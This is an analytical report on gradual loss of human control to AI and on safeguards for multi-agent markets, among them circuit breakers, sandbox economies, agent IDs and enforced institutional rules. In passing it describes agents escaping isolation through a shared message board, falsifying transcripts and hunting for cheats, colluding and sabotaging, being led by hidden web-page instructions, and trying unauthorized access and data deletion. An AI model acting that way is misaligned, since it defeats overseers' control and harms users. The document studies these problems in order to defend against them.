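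Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends it. Leaders of large organisations may likewise serve the organisation more than they control it. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and if that protection fails, people who live entirely on their investments have more to lose than people who can go back to work. Critics of the royal example pointed out that British kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. The example therefore gives little support to the idea that rulers give up power without noticing, though it does show that they can end up with a title and no control.

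Davidson also questions whether AI could remain slightly misaligned for long enough. If it were well aligned, it would warn people, and if it were badly misaligned, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. If it were only slightly misaligned, companies could set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment, and those systems would probably either succeed or sabotage the work. But when Davidson made the strongest opposing case he could, he found it more convincing than he had expected. In that scenario, most people choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, even though truthful ones are available, and the cautious minority slowly loses ground.

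Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out political conflict. They describe many feedback loops that make the problem worse but none in which people react and slow it down. He argues that, just as fear can start a bank run, fear of losing control could set off mass protests or political upheaval before AI can take over anything. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

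The objection is a reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but not that a good outcome is more likely. If one country restricts AI after protests and its rival doesn't, the protests might increase competitive pressure. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, though mainly to explain why it might fail.

### Why people might stay in charge

Drexler accepted that machines would take over tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles and trading shares, where a one-second delay can mean defeat, but he predicted that people would keep strategic ones. Strategy plays out over months or years, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and even a hurried leader has time to choose from a short list.

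People can make strategic decisions slowly and still respond fast, because they can set rules in advance and change them later. The United States, for example, has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, but that strategy provides for an overwhelming attack at short notice. Drexler expected leaders to keep their authority unless more powerful people removed them, because handing over each higher level of decision to AI would bring smaller gains and greater risk. But investors might well replace a cautious board whose company is falling behind.

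Drexler made a similar argument about AI research. Requiring a person to approve every experiment will slow the research, but people can set its objectives, or watch how it uses resources and step in when something looks wrong, without delaying it. For example, a laboratory could run 1,000 automated experiments overnight, and its staff could review the results and choose new goals in the morning. Drexler limited this argument to basic research, such as developing algorithms and training methods, because he thought such research need not affect the outside world directly. He said that applications raise different concerns, so the argument doesn't cover agents that trade or run companies.

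A broader reply is that economies have never had anyone steering them. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let people coordinate even though nobody has all the information. Suppose a city's streets can carry 600 delivery vans at rush hour, but 1,000 delivery agents each want to send one. If the city raises a rush-hour charge until only 600 are willing to pay, the agents with the least urgent deliveries wait. The city doesn't need to know which deliveries those are, who built the agents or how they make decisions. AI agents may respond to such a charge more reliably than people do.

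Korinek and Balwit list other tools of this kind, including bans, minimum standards and subsidies. Liability for damage can also make agents' operators take account of others. A tax suits activities that do some harm but are worth allowing, such as automation that destroys jobs. Unlike central control, spreading decisions among many people and machines can keep one decision-maker's mistake from becoming everyone's.

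These tools require an authority that can see what is happening and change the rules in time. Laws have often relied on practical limits that AI removes. Korinek and Balwit give the example of mass surveillance, which once needed little legal restriction because it took too much labour. The authority must also remain answerable to people, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that it won't. A city that steers its delivery agents with a charge can still stop serving its residents if they no longer have any influence over it.

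### What the disagreement depends on

Much depends on how expensive human checks are. If they cost companies 1% of their profits, Christiano and Drexler are probably right that companies can keep them and still compete. If they halve a company's growth, Critch's story becomes much more plausible. In the British survey of financial firms, far more firms used agents to support people's decisions than gave agents broad autonomy. That fits Drexler's forecast, but finance is heavily regulated and the technology is new. Comparing companies that keep human approval with otherwise similar companies that remove it would provide better evidence.

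Drexler's argument also depends on strategy and tactics staying separate. In the flash crash of 2010, people decided how much to sell and by what rule, which looked like the strategic choices. Software carried out the trades, and nobody chose the combined result. The attack on Hugging Face raises a similar doubt about research, because it grew out of an internal test that was not supposed to affect the outside world. Better isolation might have prevented this, so the incident doesn't refute Drexler's claim that research and its effects can be kept apart, but it shows that keeping them apart takes work.

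It is unclear whether more capable AI will make it easier for people and institutions to reach agreements. Sellers collude more easily when they are few and deal with each other repeatedly, and the same conditions would help governments and leading AI companies agree to keep human checks. The nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another for decades under such conditions. But a gradual loss of human influence may be more like climate change, in which the damage builds slowly and each country gains by leaving the effort to others. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree to slow down.

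It is harder to test whether money and votes would still give people influence once their labour loses its value. The closest examples are countries that live on oil revenue, because their governments depend less on taxing workers. Many of them are autocracies, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong. The comparison is imperfect, because even oil states still need people as soldiers, officials and police.

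Davidson expects people to have time to respond because the problem would develop gradually and become easier to understand, but this is true only if they can see it developing. Incomes and wages are poor indicators, since both could rise while people's influence falls. Records of how often people overrule AI systems, and whether the decision then changes, would be more informative. An organisation could also switch off an AI service for a day to find out whether its staff can still do the work.

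## Which safeguards can act quickly enough?

Suppose a faulty trading agent has lost £1 million and the loss doubles every minute. If a supervisor takes ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the agent, the loss reaches about £1 billion. If the supervisor takes five minutes, it still reaches £32 million. An automatic limit that stops the agent after ten seconds keeps the loss to about £1.1 million.

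Some safeguards help without reacting any faster. If a speed limit on the agent's trades slowed the loss to doubling every five minutes, the ten-minute supervisor would find a loss of £4 million. If the agent were allowed to risk only £2 million, the loss would stop there even with nobody watching. If the exchange could cancel the trades an hour later, the supervisor's slowness would matter much less. People often have time to set limits beforehand and repair damage afterwards, but they can rarely step in while agents are acting.

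### Human approval at machine speed

Breeden, the Bank of England deputy governor, told a central bankers' forum in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent takes 1,000 actions a minute and each approval takes 30 seconds, a company needs 500 people to keep up. A company that waits for approval may also lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues add that a capable enough system could overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

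A company could ask people to review only suspicious actions, but false alarms become a problem. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so reviewers see roughly a hundred harmless actions for every harmful one. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that people may ignore alerts that come too often, much as they skip terms of service. People also tend to trust automated systems without checking them properly.

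*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tiers of oversight. In the first, AI overseers watch the market, enforce simple rules and flag anything that looks like fraud or a spreading failure. In the second, other automated systems temporarily freeze the account or transaction and collect the relevant records. In the third, human experts review only the most complex, unfamiliar or serious cases.

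The temporary hold makes slow human judgement useful again. If it takes effect after ten seconds, the loss in the opening example stays at £1.1 million however long the experts take. But people never see the cases that the first tier misses, and if the overseers run on the same model as the agents they monitor, they may share the agents' blind spots.

### Sandbox economies

Limits are easier to enforce if agents do business in a place built for the purpose. In software, a sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Tomašev and colleagues use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They describe these economies by their origin and permeability. People may design a sandbox economy intentionally, or it may emerge as companies adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which the sandbox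 economy and the outside economy can affect each other.

| | Impermeable | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | A sealed test market for safe experiments | A supervised market whose agents also deal with real customers |
| **Emergent** | Agents that trade mostly with one another because dealing with people is impractical | AI agents taking part in the ordinary economy |

Tomašev and colleagues think that, without a change of course, a crash among agents would also be a crash in the ordinary economy. They don't recommend sealing off the agents' economy completely, because that would make it useless. They suggest making the boundary between the two economies partly permeable, for example by giving agents their own currency. Suppose agents trade in credits that they can't spend on real goods, and their owners together can convert no more than £10,000 worth a day into pounds. Even if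 an error doubled the number of credits every minute, it could drain no more than £10,000 from the outside economy on the first day.

Nobody alone controls how permeable a sandbox is. If nine companies keep their agents inside it and a tenth connects its agents directly to customers' bank accounts, problems can spread through that connection. Each company also gains customers by connecting its agents more freely. A sandbox is therefore most practical where one authority already controls the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials of this kind, such as agents that manage a university campus's energy grid or allocate water in a farming district.

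### Rules built into the market

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper on patchwork AGI by Tomašev and colleagues, sets out possible rules for such a market. Market design is the first of the paper's four layers of defence. The others are safety standards for individual agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. The table describes the main rules.

| Safeguard | What it measures | What it triggers |
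|---|---|---|
| Gated inputs and outputs | Data and actions that cross the sandbox's boundary | A filter or a person's approval before anything goes through |
| Taxes on externalities | The cost an action imposes on others | A fee when the agent acts |
| Circuit breakers | Signs of a spreading failure, such as a jump in transactions or one group taking over computing power | Higher fees or speed limits for some agents, up to a pause of all non-essential activity |
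| Identities tied to legal owners | Whether an agent has a registered cryptographic key that leads to a verified person or company | Entry to the market, and a way to trace harm to the owner |
| Reputation and stakes | An agent's past conduct, and any finding that it acted maliciously or negligently | Exclusion from the market or loss of a deposit |
| Least privilege | The role an agent has registered, such as data analyst | Access only to the tools and data that the role requires |

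Speed is less of a problem for least privilege and taxes than for the other safeguards, because neither needs anyone to raise an alarm. An agent with no permission to make payments can't make one however fast it runs. But agents can get around least privilege by combining their permissions. If one agent can read customers' files and another can send emails, together they can leak the files. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore divide the market into compartments and route requests between compartments through a monitored gateway. This makes leaks harder, but it also slows the cooperation that makes a group of agents useful.

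The booking site from earlier shows how a tax works. Each request left its own user 8 better off but the others 18 worse off. If the site charges 18 per request, the ten services stop sending routine requests, but a user who would gain 28 from an urgent one still comes out 10 ahead. The charge has to be roughly right, because at 5 all ten services would still send their requests and overload the site. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the cost of a complex chain of actions in advance may be beyond current abilities.

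The researchers give the example of a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with repetitive material makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. But agents might learn to reword old material until it counts as new. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents. At a tenth of a penny each, 100 messages would cost 10p, while ten million would cost £10,000.

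Deposits deter cheating only if they are large enough. Suppose an agent's owner can gain £5,000 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in five. Cheating would lose the owner money on average only if the deposit were more than £25,000, which a small honest business might not be able to afford. A deposit also doesn't deter an agent that causes harm by malfunctioning. Somebody must decide whether an agent broke the rules, too. For complicated work, Tomašev and colleagues expect this to be an AI judge, which others may try to manipulate. Reputation is also a weak deterrent if a cheat can register again under a new name.

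Gates can block only the routes that their designers know about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, got round their isolation through a shared message board. An attacker may also hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page follows them. A filter can stop this only if it recognises the trick. A system called CaMeL is stronger because it controls where data can go, so even an agent that the attacker has taken over can't send a customer's bank details to a forbidden address.

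Safety checks also add expense and delay, so reckless agents can be cheaper and faster than careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues argue that careful agents will lose business unless customers can tell them apart from reckless ones.

### What stock-market halts have achieved

Circuit breakers are the only one of these safeguards with a long record of use across whole markets. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Market-wide halts took effect only once before 2020, and on four days in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

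The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the March halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days, but the halts were meant to give investors time to think rather than to prevent losses. The group consisted of the exchanges that run the halts, with advisers from trading firms. Comparing prices before and after a halt also can't show what would have happened without one.

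Other studies also find benefits, along with some drawbacks. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile immediately after the March reopenings, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examines 8,896 halts in individual shares and funds on European markets in 2016. Prices were less volatile after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

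A trading halt can also cause some of the selling it is supposed to interrupt. Investors can't sell during a halt, so some sell aggressively when they fear one is coming (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). This pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives others a reason to sell. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) call this the "magnet effect" in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Their model predicts that volatility and trading increase as a halt approaches, and they found the same pattern in E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020.

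China had the worst experience with market-wide trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Both were triggered on January 4, the first trading day. On January 7 the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rules that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information. The narrow gap between the thresholds probably worsened the falls, because after the first halt investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

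The evidence for the magnet effect is mixed. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, from the exchanges' trade body, finds that traders held back just before the March 2020 halts. Guillaumie and colleagues also cite a study by Brogaard and Roshak, which made use of US regulators introducing halts for different shares at different times. It found that well-informed traders held back as prices approached a limit, and that extreme price movements became rarer and less severe. Vereckey reports that Chen concludes regulators should set wide thresholds in volatile markets and look for direct signs that trading is breaking down, as well as for falling prices. Chen saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown in March 2020, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

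AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger. Suppose that getting stuck in a trading halt costs an investor 4% on average, while selling early costs 1%. Selling early is then the better choice once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%. People would estimate that chance differently and sell at different times, but a thousand agents using the same model might all put it above 25% within the same second. Their sales would then make the halt almost certain.

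Keeping the threshold secret would make this calculation harder. It would also make it harder for agents to stay just below the limit, which is why Tomašev and colleagues favour hidden triggers that change over time. But secrecy about how long a halt will last can backfire, because it may make traders less willing to buy in a falling market. About half of the European markets that Guillaumie and colleagues examined published their thresholds, and the researchers found no clear evidence on whether publishing or secrecy is better.

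Safeguards can also interact. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at a small group of stocks with price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of a stock's ceiling grew six-fold as the market came within 3% of a trading halt. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the result is a reason to test safeguards together.

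### A kill switch for AI trading

In the same June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not announce a policy. The Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents lead them to follow one another. In January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Popowicz reported that by late September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch.

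An ordinary circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, whereas a kill switch could stop only the systems that run on a faulty model and let everyone else continue. But if half the buyers in a falling market use that model, switching it off could speed up the fall. Something similar happened in 2010, when many firms' programs paused at once and removed buyers when they were most needed.

Agents are also harder to stop than a stock exchange. If Agent A has hired Agents B and C, switching off A leaves B and C running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to keep track of every task an agent delegates, and to have a safe way to restart agents after a false alarm. Somebody must also decide in advance which activity is essential, because pausing an agent that orders medicine for a hospital might hurt people badly, while a 15-minute pause in share trading rarely does.

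Even a minute's delay can matter. Each time the stock exchanges halted share trading in March 2020, the futures exchange CME stopped trading in its related contracts by hand about a minute later, after hearing the news on a conference call. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that about 4,400 contracts were traded in between. In the opening example, the loss doubles in a minute.

### Identifying agents and undoing their actions

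Stopping a particular agent requires a way to identify it. Chan and colleagues propose "identity binding", which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when someone has a legal reason to ask. Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, so investigators could recognise the same agent on different websites and connect it to any agents it had created.

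Identifying agents makes a fast response more precise, though it doesn't stop a loss that doubles every minute. If a website sends agents through a separate channel, it can close that channel when a malicious program spreads among them, without affecting human customers. Agents will need a reason to use the channel, such as faster service. Chan and colleagues think website operators should act soon, because agents are getting better at using pages designed for people and may not need a separate channel for long.

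Agents could also carry certificates about their safety, but a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe, later TrustARC, certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

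The standards in use in late 2026 cover only part of what Chan and colleagues propose. A2A's agent cards describe what an agent can do, and AP2 can prove that a restaurant authorised a purchase. Neither gives the agent a record of conduct that follows it from one market to another. In November, banks were still finding agents in customers' accounts whose authority they couldn't verify. In June, Breeden listed other unsettled questions, including how a customer can safely authorise many transactions at once and how to stop AI companies and payment systems from building protocols that work only with their own services. The UK Treasury planned to consult on payment rules for agents, and the Bank was helping to design a new retail payment system that would support them.

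Delay in adopting good standards could be harmful, because bad ones are hard to replace. The system that directs traffic between the internet's networks lets any operator claim that its network has a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A version that can verify these claims exists, but operators have been slow to adopt it.

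The other way to cope with slow human reactions is to make actions reversible. If a bank holds every large payment by an agent for 15 minutes, a supervisor who takes ten minutes to react has time to cancel it. Two companies could also agree to reverse a deal if an independent monitor found that one side's agent had hijacked the other's. Stock markets already cancel some trades. After the March 2020 halts, options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had come in too late, although CME let its own late trades stand.

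Some harms cannot be reversed, such as an injury caused by a robot or the leak of a secret to a competitor. Once money has passed through five agents, cancelling the first payment means either cancelling the other four or deciding who bears the loss. Sellers find it harder to plan if buyers can cancel, and Chan and colleagues warn that developers and users may become careless if somebody else pays to clean up their mistakes. But a single bank or software company can make its own agents' actions reversible and benefit immediately, whereas agent IDs are useful only if others recognise them.

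### Leaks, false alarms and evasion

Tomašev and colleagues call the main weakness of their design the "leakage problem". A market of agents is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every connection that allows this can also let harm out. Human approval at the sandbox's boundary works only if few actions cross it. Suppose agents take a million actions a day and 1% of them leave the sandbox. If each takes a minute to check, reviewing them requires about 21 people working eight-hour days. If half the actions leave, it requires more than a thousand. A sandbox therefore suits mostly internal work, such as planning deliveries, better than shopping or customer service.

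False alarms matter less when the response is cheap. A pause that costs £1 million and prevents a £1 billion loss is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 0.1%. If a speed limit on a few agents costs £10,000 and works as well as the pause, the threshold falls to 0.001%. This is a good reason to start with mild measures and reserve a full halt for emergencies. However, frequent halts may teach agents to leave quickly whenever a halt seems likely, and an attacker might set off a false alarm on purpose to freeze a competitor.

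Agents can also evade a rule by splitting an action into smaller ones. If a bank delays payments above £10,000, an agent can send a hundred payments of £9,900. The bank could apply the rule to the total instead, but then it must recognise when a hundred agents work for the same owner, which again depends on reliable identities.

Agents can also avoid a pause in one marketplace by moving to another. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main European exchange halted trading, most investors also stopped trading it on smaller exchanges, which remained open, and waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Agents that buy computing power or hire other agents may have no such reason to wait, because these markets may have no main exchange whose price everyone trusts. People can also run agents on their own computers, where no provider can watch them. Chan and colleagues suggest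 that other agents could report bad behaviour by these agents, though someone would have to filter out false reports.

### Power over the infrastructure

Whoever runs the market's registry could shut out any agent, freeze its deposit and cut off its owner's income. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a group of AI agents, might take over these controls and disable them or use them against others. Less dramatic abuse seems more likely. For example, a company that ran the registry and also sold agents could rate its competitors' agents as risky, or refuse to recognise IDs from other registries. Chan and colleagues compare the problem of unrecognised IDs to review sites, where a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Keeping the triggers for a freeze secret makes abuse harder to detect, because the owner of a frozen agent can't tell whether it broke a rule.

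Central control also weakens the layers of defence. Tomašev and colleagues expect the combined layers to be strong if they fail for mostly unrelated reasons. But reputation, deposits, access rights and targeted halts all rely on the same identities, so anyone who could forge those identities would get past all four.

Dividing control among several operators reduces this danger but takes time. Suppose three independent operators each have a 10% chance of being corrupt. If any one of them can halt the market, there is a 27% chance that at least one could abuse that power. If two must agree, the chance that enough of them are corrupt falls to 2.8%, but a loss that doubles every minute keeps growing while they confer. One compromise would let any operator impose an automatic pause of a few minutes and require two to extend it. Each operator would also need a limit on how often it could impose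 a pause, or a corrupt one could keep the market closed by pausing it repeatedly.

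## Who should do which part of the safety work?

Developers build the models, deployers use them in a business, operators run the platforms where agents interact, and public authorities make and enforce rules. Each can see and change things that the others can't. When a platform operator pauses a market for a few minutes, for example, a company has to find out what its agent was doing, and somebody should have tested beforehand whether the pause would make things worse. Banking and safety engineering have both had to divide up similar work, and they offer different lessons.

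### Sound banks in an unsound system

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority checks whether each bank can survive its own losses (microprudential supervision), while the Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole (macroprudential supervision).

An action that is sensible for one bank can be dangerous when every bank takes it. Suppose a rule requires each bank to have capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, worth at least 8% of its assets. A bank with £100 billion of assets and £8 billion of capital loses £2 billion, so its capital falls to £6 billion, or 6.1% of its remaining £98 billion of assets. It can get back to 8% by selling £23 billion of assets and using the money to repay debt. A supervisor who looked only at this bank would approve the sale. But if every bank has the same loss and sells, prices fall. If the £75 billion of assets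 each bank still holds then loses 4% of its value, the bank's capital halves to £3 billion, or about 4.2% of its assets, compared with 6.1% if no bank had sold.

A macroprudential authority can require banks to build up extra capital in good years and let them use it in bad ones. It can also test firms together. In its system-wide exploratory scenario of 2023–24, the Bank of England asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same shock, combined their answers and asked again. The exercise revealed that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make, which testing the funds one at a time could not have shown.

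For AI, this suggests giving one body responsibility for the whole system and letting it tighten the rules even when every model has passed its own tests. The body might, for example, limit how much of a market's trading can depend on one model.

The comparison with bank supervision has limits. Supervisors know which firms are banks because they license them, but anyone can start a thousand agents in an afternoon. Supervisors can also measure every bank's strength in money, while safety has no common unit. A developer may replace a model before a supervisor has finished studying it. In a bank run, a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash, but lending would not stop thousands of agents from acting on a mistake they share.

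### Accidents as failures of control

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model she developed. STAMP treats an accident as a failure to keep the parts of a system within safe limits when they act together, whereas many older methods look for a chain of failed parts. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, needs the power to act, feedback on the results, and an accurate picture of what it controls.

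In July 2002 two aircraft were converging over Überlingen in Germany. Their onboard collision-avoidance systems coordinated with each other, and the cargo jet's crew received an instruction to descend while the passenger jet's crew received one to climb. The air traffic controller couldn't see these instructions and told the passenger jet to descend. Its crew followed his instruction, both aircraft descended, and 71 people died. The accident had several causes, including a short-staffed control room. But the onboard systems worked as their designers intended, and the controller's instruction might have been safe if the cargo jet had stayed level. The controller and the onboard system both had authority over the passenger jet, but neither had access to the other's instructions.

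Leveson's method of analysis asks how each control action could become unsafe. For a bank that can hold an agent's payments for 15 minutes, it would identify four possibilities:

- The bank doesn't hold a payment that a thief has ordered.
- It holds a payment when the delay does harm, such as a hospital's urgent order for medicine.
- It acts too late, after the money has passed through other accounts.
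- It releases the payment too early, before anyone understands the problem.

The next step is to ask why the bank might make each mistake. It might release a payment too early because it doesn't know that three other banks are holding payments from the same agent. The remedy is then to link the banks, and a better model inside any one of them would not help.

STAMP therefore suggests giving each safeguard to whoever has both the power to act and the information to act well. But the analysis starts from a diagram of who controls whom. Engineers can draw one for an aircraft, but agents that find one another through agent cards have no such diagram in advance, and if they have different principals, there may be no controller above them all. An agent might also look for a way around a rule that costs its principal money, which an aircraft doesn't do with its collision-avoidance system.

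### Developers: testing groups as well as single agents

A developer can change a model and run many copies of it before any customer does. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic had 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, use an early version of that model to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. It gave no other guidance on how to prove the theorem or organise themselves. The agents finished in 28.7 hours.

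Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. Requests to the model, the shared code and the shared database passed through one gateway. A classifier, a program that labels actions as allowed or forbidden, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Anthropic used several layers because it doesn't consider any single layer enough to contain a team of agents.

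The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found a channel their developer didn't know about. Anthropic's agents had an official one, where they claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work. An official channel gives reviewers an obvious place to look, though it doesn't stop agents from planning something harmful.

Some problems appeared only with large groups of agents. When agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of its 100-agent runs because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. This is the same problem as the booking site's, but inside a single company. A test with ten agents could easily have missed it. In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of what the others had done.

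The experiment still covers an easy kind of group, with one owner, one goal and a clear leader. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Agents in an open market will often meet as peers. Anthropic's experiments on groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage.

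Developers should also test their models alongside rivals' models, though they can't test every combination. Ten models can form 715 groups of four if a model can appear more than once. Running each group 30 times would take 21,450 runs for a single task, and with twenty models the number of groups rises to 8,855. A developer could test the most common combinations and publish a list of them, so that others can see which combinations remain untested.

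### Deployers: limits and a named person

The deployer is best placed to decide what an agent may spend, which data it may read and when it must ask a person. A restaurant, for example, knows that it never needs £5,000 worth of fish in a day, but the developer of its agent's model doesn't. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, similarly recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

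Deployers also need to test agents within their own systems. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's work in which a large life insurer found that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A developer's general tests might not have revealed this, because the possible damage depended on what the insurer had connected to the agents.

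Naming a safety lead helped a team of agents on the sepsis task, and companies can do the same with people. Since 2016, UK banks have had to name a senior manager for each main area of responsibility, and regulators can fine that person. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready for a 2018 computer migration, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. A company that accepts an AI vendor's test results without checking them runs the same risk.

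The named person must be able to stop the agent outside office hours as well as during them. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, and one full-time employee's working hours cover less than a quarter of that time.

### Platform operators: records and suspensions

A marketplace's operator can see both sides of a deal, which neither side's developer can, so the operator is the natural choice to keep the log. This works only if the agents can't falsify the log, as some falsified their transcripts in the July attack. Many agents also deal with each other directly. Both sides can then sign each message and keep a copy, so that neither can change the record later without detection.

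An operator that can suspend agents also needs rules about when to do so. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to write and enforce such rules. Following the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, they distinguish norms, which state who must do what and when, from rules, which add a penalty for not complying. An instruction in an agent's prompt not to fix prices is only a norm, and whether the agent complies depends on its training and goals.

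In one design, a public, machine-readable file called the manifest lists what agents may not do and the penalties for doing it. A "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined and suspended, and the conditions for moving between them. A program called the Oracle compares agents' recorded actions with the manifest, and another called the Controller applies the penalties. An agent can regain its standing through good conduct. The system evaluates only agents' visible actions, so it can apply the same rules to agents from any developer.

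The simplest version has two standings and about three settings, but it imposes the same suspension for a small pricing oddity as for a cartel. A version with four standings can respond more fairly, but requires someone to choose at least 18 settings. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this moves the alignment problem from designing agents to designing institutions.

One proof shows that agents have no reason to break a rule if the penalty is larger than the most they could gain. It assumes that every violation is penalized. If the Oracle misses some violations, the penalty has to be larger, as with the deposits discussed earlier.

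*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a simulated market. Two firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and the price of each product fell as its total output rose. In such a market, firms can collude by dividing the products between them.

For example, suppose two firms can each make two products at no cost, and each product's price is 12 minus the number of units of it on the market. If both firms compete in both products, each makes four units of each. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 32 a round. If each firm instead makes six units of one product and leaves the other to its competitor, the price rises to 6 and each earns 36. Customers pay 50% more per unit, although the firms have never discussed prices. A penalty of more than 4 a round would make this arrangement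 less profitable for each firm than competing.

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions, using six pairings of language models. Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 runs without any rules and in 5 of the 90 with enforced rules. Writing a ban into the agents' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion. The Controller never altered the agents' production decisions, so the drop under enforced rules came from the penalties and from what the agents knew about the rules.

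These results are encouraging, but the market was unusually easy to police. It had only two firms, its outcomes were public, and the researchers knew which kind of collusion to look for. A real firm might make only one product because it is good at it, and an Oracle that monitored only which firm made what could punish that firm unfairly. Real agents could also move to a market with weaker rules. The result for the written ban is perhaps more useful, because the ban failed even in this easy market. In the simulated towns, too, clear rules against theft and violence had failed to restrain some models.

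Publishing the rules helps only if someone enforces them. The agents in the July attack kept searching for a better cheat because they wrongly believed that somebody would check their transcripts. An accurate public list of checks would have removed that reason to search, but the agents would also have learned from it that cheating was safe.

### Public authorities: system-wide tests

Public authorities can test conditions that no company has a reason or the information to test. The simulations that Breeden mentioned in June are an early example. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated financial market in which agents based on language models work as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money among investments (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

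BIS's *Project Logos* will compare language-model agents with simpler managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. It will examine how the agents interpret information, allocate capital and respond to constraints over time. According to the project's poster, its aims include identifying what makes agents behave alike, examining whether stress and uncertainty amplify the effects, and exploring ways to change the agents' behaviour.

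The comparison with rule-based managers helps show whether language models are causing managers to make similar decisions. If both kinds of manager sell together after bad news, the cause may be the news or the market's rules, but if only the language-model managers do, the models are a more likely cause. A remedy could also help a good deal without making the agents independent. For 1,000 traders, lowering the correlation between their orders from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the typical imbalance between purchases and sales by about 42%.

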